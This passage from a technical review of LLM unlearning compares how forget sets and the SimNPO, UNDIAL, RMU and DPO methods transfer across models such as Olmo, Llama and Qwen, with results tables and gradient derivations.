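Jha and colleagues tested a wider range of models with CleanSlate, their collection of songs and books. The goal was to make each model stop reciting up to 50 works, and they built the forget sets by searching a large corpus for related text. One search covered part of Olmo 3's pretraining data and used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. It produced about 2,400 to 3,000 training examples per model.

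Jha and colleagues drew each model's forget set from the works that model could recite, so the sets were not identical. The experiment therefore shows how well one recipe transfers between models, not how well a single forget set does. It also concerns recited text, so the results may not carry over to facts about a person.

Jha and colleagues first used SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. The number of extractable windows in the requested works fell by 43.1% in Olmo-3-32B, 39.3% in Gemma-3-12B, 28.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 14.6% in Nemotron-9B, but by only 1.6% in Qwen3-8B and 1.0% in Olmo-3-7B. Two other searches gave similar results, with drops from 1.5% to 47.8%. The text came from Olmo's training data, but this does not explain the ranking, since one Olmo model had the largest drop and the other the smallest.

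The results changed completely when Jha and colleagues used the same forget sets with other unlearning methods. The table compares three methods on three of the models, using the forget sets from the BM25 search. The last method, RMU, pushes a model's internal states on the forget text towards a random direction.

| Model | Requested works, SimNPO | Other works, SimNPO | Requested works, UNDIAL | Other works, UNDIAL | Requested works, RMU | Other works, RMU |
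|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 51.2% | 100.0% | 91.8% | 97.0% | 94.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.0% | 2.9% | 97.8% | 79.6% | -0.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.1% | 96.7% | 79.0% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

UNDIAL removed an average of 98.2% of the extractable windows in the requested works, compared with 10.5% for SimNPO. The sets that had seemed useless for Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B were therefore good enough to stop nearly all the recitation. But UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the extractable windows in the other works, so it suppressed recitation in general, not just of the requested songs and books.

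UNDIAL was applied more aggressively than SimNPO. It made two passes over the forget set and gave forgetting the same weight as retaining, while SimNPO made one pass and gave forgetting an eighth of the weight. These settings probably account for some of the gap between them.

RMU shows even more clearly the risk of reusing settings across models. With the same coefficient, layer and learning rate for all three models, it hardly affected Olmo-3-7B or Qwen3-8B, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the reasoning benchmark BBH fell from 64.6% to about zero. Reusing these settings on a second model could do far more harm than reusing the forget set.

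A better forget set did not make the results similar across models either. When Jha and colleagues trained directly on every passage that the test uses from the requested works, RMU removed 98.8% of the extractable windows in Llama, 79.0% in Olmo and 24.5% in Qwen.

### How much unfamiliar text matters depends on the method

The formulas explain some of these differences, and they also suggest how each method would treat a borrowed set. GA pushes hardest on tokens that the model finds unlikely, and NPO begins with the same weight for every example. SimNPO starts differently. Let $m$ be the (geometric) average probability that the model gives to each token of a forget example. With the settings that Jha and colleagues used, the loss is

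$$L_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}=-\log\sigma(-2\log m)=\log(1+m^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its gradient is the gradient of the average log probability multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2m^2}{1+m^2}.$$

The weight is 1 for a passage the model predicts perfectly. It is 0.73 at $m=0.76$, roughly the level needed for a 100-character passage to count as extractable, and 0.02 at $m=0.1$. SimNPO therefore gives almost no weight to text the model predicts poorly. This may be why the retrieved sets had so little effect on some models. Search results contain a lot of text around the requested lyrics, and a model that predicts most of it poorly would get only a weak training signal. Training directly on the requested works removed at least 96% of the extractable windows in all six models.

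UNDIAL has a similar property. It takes the original model's probabilities for the next token, makes the token from the forget set much less likely, and trains the model towards the result. In Jha and colleagues' version, it subtracts 10 from the token's logit, the raw score behind its probability. If the original probability was $p$, the new target is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{-10}}{p\,e^{-10}+1-p}.$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 gets a target of 0.0004, and the model's other candidates share the rest in their original proportions. With the usual distillation loss, the initial gradient on a token's logit is $p-p'$, the model's probability minus the target. This is about 0.90 for the 0.9 token and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.01. With GA, the magnitudes are 0.10 and 0.99, so the less likely token gets the larger update.

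A borrowed forget set should therefore be less risky with SimNPO or UNDIAL than with GA, because facts that the new model never learned would hardly affect the training. Kim and colleagues measured the harm from unknown facts using GA, so their results may overstate the danger for methods like SimNPO and UNDIAL. However, training only weakly on unfamiliar text does not help remove facts that the borrowed set omits. It also does not guarantee that the model keeps its other knowledge, since UNDIAL still suppressed most of the other songs and books.

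### Responses that come from the model itself

UNDIAL also shows that a developer can reuse the forget text across models without reusing the target response. Two models can train on the same sentence about the singer, and the method computes a target for each during training, based on that model's own next most likely answers. If the second most likely birthplace is Nashville for one model and Philadelphia for the other, they will learn different replacements, and the developer doesn't need to write either one.

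Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another, needs more preparation. Jin and colleagues had each model write a false biography to prefer and a normal description to reject. Training on these pairs lowered the score on the targets from 79.6 to 41.9 in LLaMA3 and from 51.8 to 26.6 in Phi-3. But LLaMA3's trivia score also fell, from 53.5 to 25.8, and they think that rewarding made-up facts encourages the model to make up others. A false biography written by another model might work just as well, because it does not have to match anything the new model has memorised. The normal description is more likely to need rebuilding for each model.

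The same refusal training affected the two models very differently, even though refusals should be the easiest response to share, since "I do not know the answer" is the same for every model. It cut LLaMA3's score on the targets from 79.6 to 33.1 but left Phi-3's almost unchanged at 51.7. Phi-3's other scores barely moved either, which suggests that the training was too weak for that model, not that the refusal was unsuitable.

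Even in LLaMA3, refusal depended on the form of the prompt. The score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but on fill-in-the-blank sentences it fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The training examples were questions, and the model evidently learned to refuse questions. When a developer reuses a refusal set on a new model, the range of prompts in the set may matter more than which model wrote them.

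### Broad subjects and famous people

For broad subjects, a shared forget set is normal. WMDP, a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge, comes with one forget corpus for all models, made up of biology papers from PubMed and documents from GitHub. Jha and colleagues describe a method by Zhu and colleagues that generates forget data from only the name of a subject. They also cite a finding by Pal and colleagues that small parts of a benchmark's forget set can work as well as all of it.

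If a small part of the forget set is enough, the exact choice of examples can't matter much, and a set that works for one model should work for another. This probably doesn't apply to facts about people. Papers on a dangerous subject share vocabulary and ideas, so unlearning some of them may affect the rest. A person's birthplace, employer and husband have much less in common, and Kim and colleagues found that unlearning some facts about an author did not specifically affect the others.

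Nearly all the evidence on real people comes from celebrities. Models tend to memorise the same well-known facts, so this evidence should make reusing one model's forget set on another look more effective than it would be for other people. For someone with one Wikipedia article, a smaller model may have memorised few or none of the facts in a set built from a larger model.

Facts about famous people may be harder to remove. Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that strongly memorised content needs a stronger unlearning signal. A MAGE set built from model A and reused on model B would weight facts by how often A mentions them. If A often mentions the singer's awards and B often mentions her early albums, the set could contain all the right facts but too few examples about the albums. A developer could correct this by repeating the examples about facts that B has memorised most strongly,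 without rebuilding the set.

The training stage also matters, because facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Suppose a company fine-tuned one of its models on customer records, and another model learned the same records in pretraining. Unlearning with one forget set could remove a customer's details from the first model but not the second. This might look like a failure of the forget set to transfer, even if both models had memorised the same facts.

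Model size has no such consistent effect in these experiments. With SimNPO and retrieved text, the two largest models responded most, but Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are about the same size, responded very differently. On TOFU, the 1B Llama was harder to make forget than the 7B one with plain GA, but easier when the loss included a penalty. A developer cannot predict from size alone how many steps a new model will need, and has to tune the training for each model even with the same forget set.
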